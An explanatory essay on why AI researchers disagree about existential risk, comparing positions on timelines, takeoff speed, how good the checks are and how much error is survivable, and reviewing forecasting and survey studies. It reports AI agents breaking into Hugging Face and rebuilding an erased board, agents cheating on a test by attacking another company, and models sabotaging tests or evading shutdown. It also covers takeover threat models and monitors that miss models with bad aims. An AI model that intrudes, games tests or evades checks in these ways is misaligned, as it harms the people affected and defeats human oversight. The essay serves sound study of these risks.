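Few people estimate the risk for every combination of answers. Most have a firm answer to one or two of the four questions and looser answers to the rest, and the policies they recommend follow mainly from the firm ones. The table summarises seven positions, using each person's or group's latest statement. Not everyone answers all four questions directly, so some entries are inferences from the policy they recommend. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

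| Position | When? | How fast after that? | How good are the checks? | How much error is survivable? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Perhaps in a year or two, probably within two decades | Fast | Tests on weak systems miss flaws that appear in dangerous ones | Almost none | Don't build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe |
| Paul Christiano | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year | Probably fast | Good enough for a few more model generations | Little, especially if someone steals the AI | Pause work on better algorithms until companies are secure |
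| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research, probably in 2027 | Probably fast | Too weak at the present pace | Little | Slow the AI companies substantially |
| Dario Amodei | Dangerous groups of agents within 6 to 12 months | Too fast for present safeguards | Safeguards can work, given more time | Some, if companies and governments act | Slow the whole industry and strengthen safeguards |
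| Geoffrey Irving | Superintelligence in 2 to 3 years, perhaps 10 to 20 | Possibly fast | Unproven once AI surpasses its supervisors | Little for serious alignment failures | Slow down now and study more alignment methods |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation around 2040 | Probably no explosion from software alone | Not central to the argument | Enough that disaster within a few years is unlikely | Plan now, but don't pause yet |
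| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Rapid progress, with no date for superintelligence | People and institutions set the pace of its effects | Much better for some tasks than others | More, if society prepares | Reform institutions and make society more resilient |

### Why does MIRI want to stop?

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction. The argument has four steps: AI won't stop improving once it reaches human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

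For the first step, MIRI points to how quickly AI has passed human experts in some fields. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. And a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed.

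MIRI's conclusion depends on the last two steps, that present methods produce the wrong goals and that the wrong goals are lethal. If both are true, a later arrival of superintelligence only postpones the disaster, unless people use the time to find better methods. The date could therefore move by twenty years without changing MIRI's policy. Evidence that people can reliably give AI the right goals, or that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals is survivable, would change it.

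### Would a three-year window change MIRI's conclusion?

In August 2025 *The Problem* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where Ryan Greenblatt disputed its claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon after. He said this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in pictures, and that even Go fits only if "doing Go at all" means beating a top professional. For many of these tasks, getting from the first stage to the second took AI years or decades.

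A defender of the essay conceded that the passage exaggerated, but asked whether the conclusion would change if people had three years to work with AI of roughly human ability before it became obviously superintelligent.

Greenblatt replied that he rejects the essay's confidence in disaster and its view that not building superintelligence is the best or only remedy, partly because he disagrees with it about takeoff speed. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, went further and judged an AI takeover about three times less likely with such a window. Shlegeris still put the overall chance of a takeover at about 35%, a high estimate that he reached by different reasoning.

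Yudkowsky denied that a gradual takeoff removes the problem of the first critical try. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However long its owners spend with it while it is young and harmless, they eventually have to rely on what they learned then when it can burn the city down. He argued that this holds whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

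Shlegeris accepted that the two situations differ but not that lessons from the first will probably fail in the second. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, for example, and anyone who predicts failure has to say which difference will cause it. He then distinguished the level of ability at which AI systems start to plot against people from the level at which a plot would succeed.

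- If plotting starts well before it could succeed, developers can study it in systems that are too weak to win, try remedies and see which ones work.
- If plotting starts only well after it could succeed, developers will for a while have very capable systems that aren't plotting, and can use them to work on alignment.

Developers get at least one of the advantages unless the two levels are close together. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that they get neither, since even a large difference in ability might then last only a few weeks.

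Yudkowsky answered that too many things change at once. If two dozen things differ between systems whose failures people can observe and systems whose failures would kill them, developers might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but the remaining six would still surprise them. He also doubted that even two thirds of the solutions developed on weaker systems would work on the deadly ones, and thought two thirds would not be enough.

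Yudkowsky and Shlegeris's dispute about takeoff speed has become a dispute about verifiability, specifically about how many flaws stay hidden however long the window is. Yudkowsky thinks these flaws alone exceed what the world can survive, so no realistic window is long enough. Shlegeris thinks there may be few enough of them for a three-year window to make a large difference.

Yudkowsky allowed that one answer could change the policy. If a couple more years of testing were enough, he wrote, people might be able to get them through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. But he didn't expect companies to take even those two years, or to succeed if they did.

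Greenblatt described a possible good outcome in which a company has well-aligned AI researchers that are slightly better than top human experts and together do three million researcher-years of work each year. If each works at 50 times human speed, the company has the equivalent of 60,000 of them. Assigning a fifth to safety gives 12,000, each of whom would do more than eight years' work in two months and 25 years' work in six. Greenblatt argued that someone who expects disaster even then has to believe that takeoff is extremely fast or that alignment is extremely difficult.

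A contributor to the essay objected that this approach assumes success from the start, because the AIs doing the research are already aligned. Greenblatt replied that it reduces the problem to aligning AI of roughly human ability. He gave about a 60% chance that such systems would not be scheming, and about a 35% chance that they would not be scheming and that handing them the alignment work would also go well. He saw some other routes to safety, but said he would be very sceptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3% if it did not at least include the option of a long pause.

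Three years was also a generous assumption. Greenblatt expected at least six to twelve months in which AI would be very helpful for safety research, and the exchange took place more than a year before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. The two sides disagree less about the danger when the window is shorter.

### Why does Christiano want to pause now?

Christiano's forecast is the most alarming of the seven for the coming year. He presented it in November 2026, in his interview with Patel and in three talks that Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Hinton lectures in *AI #196*. He gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably above 10% if developers go at full speed without burdensome precautions.

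On error tolerance, these numbers imply that about three in ten cases where superintelligence arrives end in a takeover, if the whole 10% comes from those cases. If Christiano's 50% chance of disaster at full speed applied to those cases instead, the risk for the year would be about 17%, which fits his statement that it would be well above 10%.

The case for pausing now depends on whether companies could still slow down later. Christiano thinks it quite likely that people would lose control of their AI systems during a rapid intelligence explosion. A company that expected this might want to hold back its newest model, but its security is too weak to stop a determined government from stealing it. Patel summarises the worry as China stealing the superintelligence halfway through the explosion, after which American companies could not risk stopping, even if they saw their own models going wrong.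 Christiano also doubts that today's risk assessment methods would detect the problem in time.

Poor security shortens the correction window just when people need to lengthen it. This argument would hold even for someone fairly optimistic about alignment. Someone who thought developers had an 80% chance of controlling superintelligence would still want them to be able to stop in the other 20% of cases. The argument depends more on when superintelligence arrives. If it were fifteen years away, companies could improve their security while continuing their research.

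As a side effect, the proposal could make the later takeoff faster, because chip buying would continue while software research was paused. Christiano can answer that a secure company, unlike an insecure one, could then choose to go slowly. That answer is convincing only if companies or governments choose to do so.

According to Mowshowitz, Christiano's picture of how AI could go wrong is very close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano says that what was a hypothetical risk at some point in the future is now a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave these views in an interview as a private citizen. His policy position therefore changed almost entirely because he now expects the risk sooner.

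### What did Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on?

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Their main disagreement was about the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 produces AI more competent than any human expert, which Kokotajlo puts above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10% to 20% for the next three years.

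Erdil doubts that better software alone can drive explosive progress. The feedback loop would have to produce many tenfold improvements in efficiency, with little new real-world data, to deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it can, and METR's finding doesn't settle the question.

His median date for full automation is 2040, but by next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

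Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. In his view, the automated researchers would soon fix weaknesses that look fundamental today, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn.

Patel described Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him. He claims that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems within a couple of years unless they substantially slow the AI companies. A prediction that depends on policy is easy to mistake for a prediction of doom. Kokotajlo's forecast would also look wrong if people followed his advice and it worked.

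Although their odds differed, both thought the situation serious enough that society needs a workable plan for a transformed world. Both also wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if safe superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty. They disagreed about whether to pause now. Erdil thinks it is too early, and the episode's subtitle suggests one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom has a similar worry about pausing too early.

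A rough calculation shows how the two could agree on one policy but not another. Suppose half of all intelligence explosions would end in disaster, and a precaution would prevent a fifth of those disasters. The precaution would then reduce the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points for someone who gives an explosion a 50% chance, and by 2 points for someone who gives it 20%. If better relations with China are worth pursuing for a reduction of half a point, both people will support them. If a pause is worthwhile only for a reduction of at least 3 points, only the first person will support it.

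In this example, Erdil's estimate could fall to 10% without changing his view of China, because the benefit would still be a full point. Kokotajlo's could fall to 30% before he stopped supporting the pause. A different view of the software loop's strength would change either position, since Erdil's late date and Kokotajlo's early one both depend on it.

Another crux Patel identifies is how well AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumber and outthink them, and whether the fairly good behaviour of today's models is evidence about that. Someone who took it as strong evidence might think only a quarter of explosions would end in disaster. At a 20% chance of an explosion, the precaution would then remove just 1 percentage point of risk. That would still justify diplomacy, but it is further from justifying a pause.

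### Why do Amodei and Irving both want to slow down?

Amodei and Irving are more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is. Both still want AI development to slow down, but because of different concerns.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. ABC News reports that he proposed a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with the commands and values of responsible people. A few days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained publicly that threats to human survival were getting too little attention.

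Amodei's warning that groups of agents might take over the internet within a year doesn't depend on superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were far from superhuman at everything, and more of them with slightly better skills could do much more damage. Someone who agreed with Erdil about takeoff could still support Amodei's proposal. The proposal does depend on the belief that safeguards are behind but can catch up, because a modest delay would otherwise achieve little.

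The call is compatible with Amodei's old expectation, as Irving remembers it, that good behaviour would carry over to more capable models, though the call sounds more cautious. A developer can expect good behaviour to carry over in general and still need more time to deal with agents that cheat on a test by attacking another company.

Irving doubts that expectation once models surpass their supervisors, so his conclusion depends on verifiability. He told Reed that governments should ideally have slowed AI down already and should otherwise do it now. He gave this advice while accepting that superintelligence might take another ten to twenty years, so it doesn't depend on his short forecast being right.

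Irving favors slowing down partly because he thinks little would be lost. People have barely begun to use the models they already have, and he thinks that even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years, the economy would keep benefiting as people learned to use them. He accepts that better models would be more useful, but prefers the extra time. Someone who believes a pause would sacrifice a decade of medical progress could share all four of Irving's answers and still oppose a pause.

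He describes three levels of government action.

1. Any government can strengthen its own defences against biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI persuasion, without waiting for others.
2. Governments and companies can pause for a few months just before training a very dangerous model, and move staff and computers to safety. During such a pause, developers could afford to use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower.
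3. Several countries can agree to a longer slowdown by treaty.

Irving thinks fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and the leaders of a few countries, could together slow the race. In his experience, the company chiefs will consider only steps that others take too. This fits Amodei's proposal that the industry and governments act together. The chiefs' reluctance to act alone is also reasonable, because a careful company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a careless one.

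Irving still disagrees sharply with MIRI. When Yudkowsky said at a debate in August 2026 that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving hopes to train AI systems to expose each other's tricks, and he illustrates how this might work with the example of Lyndon Johnson. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched senators wander in and out of the chamber and called it when his side happened to be ahead. Irving says this trick worked because the game was badly designed. An equally skilled opponent could have told everyone about it, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

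Irving and Yudkowsky can support the same slowdown this year while expecting to use it differently. Irving wants time to find out which alignment methods work, and would presumably let companies continue once some did. Yudkowsky thinks the world is nowhere near having methods that work. An agreement between them might last for years before anyone had to decide when it should end.

### What if institutions set the pace?

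Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to transform society, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. For example, a hospital has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and rebuild its procedures before even an excellent system changes much. They propose reforming institutions and building up society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

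The case for investing in resilience rests mainly on the expectation that the wider world will change slowly. This position's view of the gap between checkable and open-ended work also supports it, but resilience would still be a good investment if that gap closed. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics would help whether AI arrives early or late, and whether the danger comes from a misaligned system or from a criminal using an obedient one.

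The main objection is that an intelligence explosion inside a company wouldn't depend on hospitals adopting AI, so slow adoption elsewhere might give no protection. Resilience might still make a takeover harder, for example by leaving fewer insecure computers for a rogue system to use, but nobody knows how much it would help against a superintelligence.

Mowshowitz suggests two tests for any plan. It should be possible to carry out in time if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and it should still work if superintelligence arrives later. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Slow institutional reform easily passes the second test but probably fails the first. A plan that works only as an emergency response in 2027 fails the second.

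Resilience is also nearly the same policy as Irving's first level of government action, although he expects superintelligence within a few years. He wants defences partly because governments can build them without anyone's agreement, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want them because they expect AI to cause harm through many ordinary weaknesses in society.

### How can people who share a date want opposite policies?

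OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is within the range of dates Kokotajlo gives for the full automation of AI research. This is a target rather than a forecast, but the company evidently considers it realistic. Kokotajlo, however, wants governments or the companies themselves to delay the milestone.

OpenAI and Kokotajlo agree on that date but disagree about the period around it. OpenAI's published view relies on gradual progress and on developers slowing down at critical moments. Kokotajlo expects those moments to come so quickly that, at the present pace, people will probably lose control. Resolving this disagreement would require evidence about whether people can find and repair serious flaws in the months after that date.

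Opposite policies can also come from different views about politics. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter thought it would be crazy to give less than a 15% chance that alignment needs many years of difficult thinking that AI can't speed up much. The commenter considered this chance high enough to make an indefinite pause basically necessary. Shlegeris replied that someone who believed this might do more good by working on the other 85% of cases, where alignment needs less time. A contributor to the essay preferred a moratorium because it would help in the widest range of cases, which makes it attractive to people who are unsure what will happen.

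The choice of policy depends on how likely each option is to be adopted. Suppose campaigners can push for only one of two policies. A worldwide pause would remove 90% of the danger, but campaigning would give it only a 2% chance of happening. Better safety practices at the leading companies would remove 10%, and campaigning would give them a 50% chance. On average, campaigning for the pause would remove 1.8% of the danger, and campaigning for safety practices would remove 5%. If public opinion shifted so that the pause had a 10% chance, it would remove 9% on average and become the better choice, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

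## Why does new evidence not settle the debate?

Estimates of the danger still differ widely. In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Both can read the same published research, and new results appear every month. Several studies have tried to find out why those results do so little to reduce the disagreement.

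### Did eight weeks of discussion bring the two sides closer?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

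For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
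|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the political response to AI that spring. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. In other adversarial collaborations, too, only a minority of participants have clearly changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project was also a hard test because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so it can't show how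 someone with no firm opinion would respond to the same arguments.

### Which events would change their minds?

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising few dozen, nearly all about events before 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if the event didn't happen. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 in both cases.

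| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
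| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

Answering the METR question would narrow the disagreement more than answering any other question. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%.

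Sceptics who think the risk is very low must also expect that alarming evidence will probably not appear. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The two groups would also be swayed by different evidence. A solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views, because the sceptics had never expected alignment to fail badly enough to kill everyone. They cared more about whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would seek power. For each group, the most informative question was whether experts like themselves would change their minds.

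Progress in AI's abilities mattered surprisingly little to either side. The participants' forecasts imply that if AI solved new mathematical problems, the concerned group should become slightly less worried and the sceptics barely more worried. Faster American economic growth, averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

Some of these figures are fragile. In a ten-minute forecast, assuming that deadly AI accidents happened raised the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long forecast shown in the table, the same assumption lowered it to 17%. Both answers make sense, since such accidents would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

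Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each event separately, so the 5% figure isn't an upper limit on the effect of evidence. A sceptic who would raise their risk estimate to about 1% after either a METR finding or deadly accidents might raise it much higher after both.

### What do people disagree about when they argue in public?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, up to March 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared both versions with the source and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values and definitions.

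Guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

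The models then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares these with the topics the speakers discussed.

| Type of claim | Share of premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
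| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

More of the speakers' arguments were about present facts than about anything else, but facts caused only about a fifth of the root disagreements. A new benchmark score or incident report is a present fact. Two people can accept it immediately and still disagree about what caused it and what will happen next.

The comparison of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy shows how closely the debate follows the four questions. They agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. On takeoff speed, they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about two questions of error tolerance: whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure, and whether past success in countering new dangers is evidence about dangers that allow no recovery. Four further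 disagreements followed from the one about takeoff speed.

The study's 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, by people whom one podcast host chose to interview, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, which is good evidence that the models read the transcripts accurately. Koçak and colleagues find their results somewhat encouraging, because researchers can test claims about causes and check forecasts against later events, but can't resolve a conflict of values that way. They worry that the dispute could harden into one about identity before the claims are tested.

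### Do people's answers come in bundles?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected future AI to have no goals of its own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

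| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers give the more worrying answer both on how soon advanced AI will arrive and on how hard it will be to switch off. Logic alone doesn't explain this, because an early date doesn't in itself make a system harder to switch off. A person's general picture of AI may be shaping both answers. If so, evidence against one answer would leave the general picture and the other answer largely unchanged.

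Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the averages for that group are rough.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help. It might, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had learned the arguments well, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points.

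### How can the same evidence push two people further apart?

Suppose Carla and Dan both think there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff but disagree about error tolerance. Carla thinks a fast takeoff would lead to catastrophe 60% of the time and a slow one 10% of the time. Dan thinks people would recover from most failures and puts the figures at 3% and 0.5%.

A trustworthy study then reports that AI is speeding up AI research. Carla and Dan agree that such a result had an 80% chance of appearing if takeoff will be fast, and a 20% chance if it will be slow. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have a fast takeoff and 80 have a slow one. The result appears in 16 of the fast worlds and 16 of the slow ones, so Carla and Dan should both raise their estimate of a fast takeoff from 20% to 50%.

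| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the study | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe after the study | 35% | 1.75% |
| If takeoff were certain to be fast | 60% | 3% |
| If takeoff were certain to be slow | 10% | 0.5% |

Neither has made a mistake. They agreed about takeoff both before and after the study, and each now thinks catastrophe is 1.75 times as likely as before. But the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 33. Even proof that takeoff would be slow would leave them almost ten points apart. To come closer than that, they need evidence about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

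*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which rational people can't go on disagreeing if they started with the same probabilities and each knows what the other now believes. The theorem doesn't apply to Carla and Dan, because they already disagreed about recovery at the start. Real people rarely start with the same probabilities either, and nobody has watched a civilisation go through takeoff often enough to know which starting point is right.

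### What does it mean when a company catches a model misbehaving?

Some evidence bears on two questions. When a company catches a model sabotaging a test, it learns that the model has bad aims and that the company's checks can detect them. Observers may find this alarming or reassuring, depending on what they already believed.

Suppose catastrophe happens only if a model has bad aims and the checks on it are weak. Strong checks catch a model with bad aims 90% of the time. Weak checks catch one 20% of the time and wrongly flag a model with good aims 2% of the time. Erin is sure that the aims are bad but thinks the checks are equally likely to be strong or weak. Farid is sure that the checks are weak but thinks the aims are equally likely to be good or bad. So both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%.

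Then the company catches the model. Erin learns that the checks are probably strong, and her estimate falls to 18%. Farid learns that the aims are probably bad, and his rises to 91%. They started with the same estimate and saw the same event, and both updated correctly. Reactions to the attack on Hugging Face split in a similar way. Some people were impressed that companies had found and stopped it, and others were shocked that it had happened.

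People may also picture different events from the same description. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecast about an AI resisting shutdown. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless laboratory result that only technically counts as resistance.

People learn less when a model passes its tests than when it fails. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability methods can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". In the example, a pass would lower Farid's estimate of bad aims only from 50% to 45%. If he knew that the checks caught 90% of models with bad aims, and false alarms were as rare as before, a pass would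 lower his estimate to 9%. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools for measuring safety, and one reason to want them is that years of good test results may otherwise change few minds.

### Can someone accept an early date and stay calm?

A forecaster can expect advanced AI sooner without raising their estimate of the overall risk, if they still expect a long gap before AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project already expected such a gap. They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, close to the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

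Suppose a sceptic had expected the earlier milestone in 2060 and now expects it in 2030. If the later milestone also moves 30 years earlier, it falls in 2420, still more than three centuries after 2100. The sceptic has accepted all the evidence about dates, but their estimate of the risk of catastrophe this century has hardly changed.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, kill half of humanity or make human life very bad. Much of their dispute about catastrophe this century is therefore about speed.

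In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander also forecasts dates and speed separately. What he calls the "superhuman gap" begins once AI could take over nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, and it ends once AI is plainly a better thinker than history's best minds in nine in ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. These estimates could stay the same even if the gap began five years early.

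Someone who accepts an early date for advanced AI can reasonably still expect a slow takeoff if they have separate grounds for it, such as Ben's belief that AI research will run short of computing power. Their position is less convincing if they predict a longer takeoff each time they accept an earlier date. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is also harder to reconcile with a slow takeoff than a high score on a mathematics test is, because the feedback that makes the date earlier should also speed up the takeoff.

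### Do people mean the same thing by the same words?

Small differences in wording can produce large differences in probability estimates. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that is known to have a star on one side and may have one on three others. With the same information, people could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single percentage may not show which of these questions a person is answering.

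Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found similar problems in its questions. One reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that faithfully served their interests. Another asked what "avoiding shutdown" requires. It might mean renting servers from several companies, so that another copy of the system can start up if someone deletes one, or it might mean breaking into secure data centres and surviving there, which is much harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of a server at Hugging Face and rebuilt a message board that staff had erased. Sceptics and concerned participants could easily disagree about whether that comes close to the METR finding they had made forecasts about.

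Reports of faster AI research can cause the same confusion. "AI has doubled the pace of research" could mean that researchers get twice as much done, or that models improve twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra estimates that doubling researchers' output makes models improve only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, while doubling the pace of improvement takes roughly ten times the labour. Two people could therefore make the same claim but disagree widely about how close AI is to doing the research alone.

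### Will the decisive evidence come in time?

Irving thinks new evidence may not settle the debate in time. He doesn't expect several basic disputes about AI to be resolved until it is too late to change course, and his 50% is a rough figure that reflects how open they remain. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

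Irving's argument depends on how the four questions combine. The best evidence about whether a superhuman system will behave well would come from observing one. If takeoff is slow and people can survive a failure, they can build such a system, see what it does and correct it. If takeoff is fast and the first serious failure is fatal, they would learn the answer too late to use it. The people most worried about a fast takeoff therefore have the most reason to act on weak evidence, the kind of evidence sceptics are least willing to accept.

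A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify alarm about almost any new technology. If no result before the disaster could count against the danger, the argument cannot be refuted. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the lack of decisive evidence as a sign of high risk, because decisive evidence could arrive late whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Irving's argument does support the narrower claim that waiting for agreement is itself risky.

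Henry reports that Paul Christiano made a related point at the end of a talk in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano said that catastrophe is plausible enough that people need to prepare, whether the chance is 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry adds that the odds should affect how much people spend on understanding AI systems, but not whether they try to. This argument works for precautions that are cheap and useful in any case, but less well for a long pause, which would be costly enough that people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 50% could reasonably disagree about it.

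Some useful evidence already exists, but only inside AI companies. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) warns that companies develop AI internally, often in private, and considers this a serious threat to society. METR saw much more at Anthropic than it could publish. Outsiders who trust METR's judgement can change their views a lot based on its conclusions, while others can rely only on the evidence it published. Publishing the rest would help settle the disagreement between them.

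### Have any of the cruxes moved?

The opposing view is that evidence is settling the debate, but slowly. Forecasts made in 2022 give this some support. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters in that year's tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts said 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then happened.

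Such a record should make people trust long timelines less. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can misjudge how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right that people would notice and fix AI's failures.

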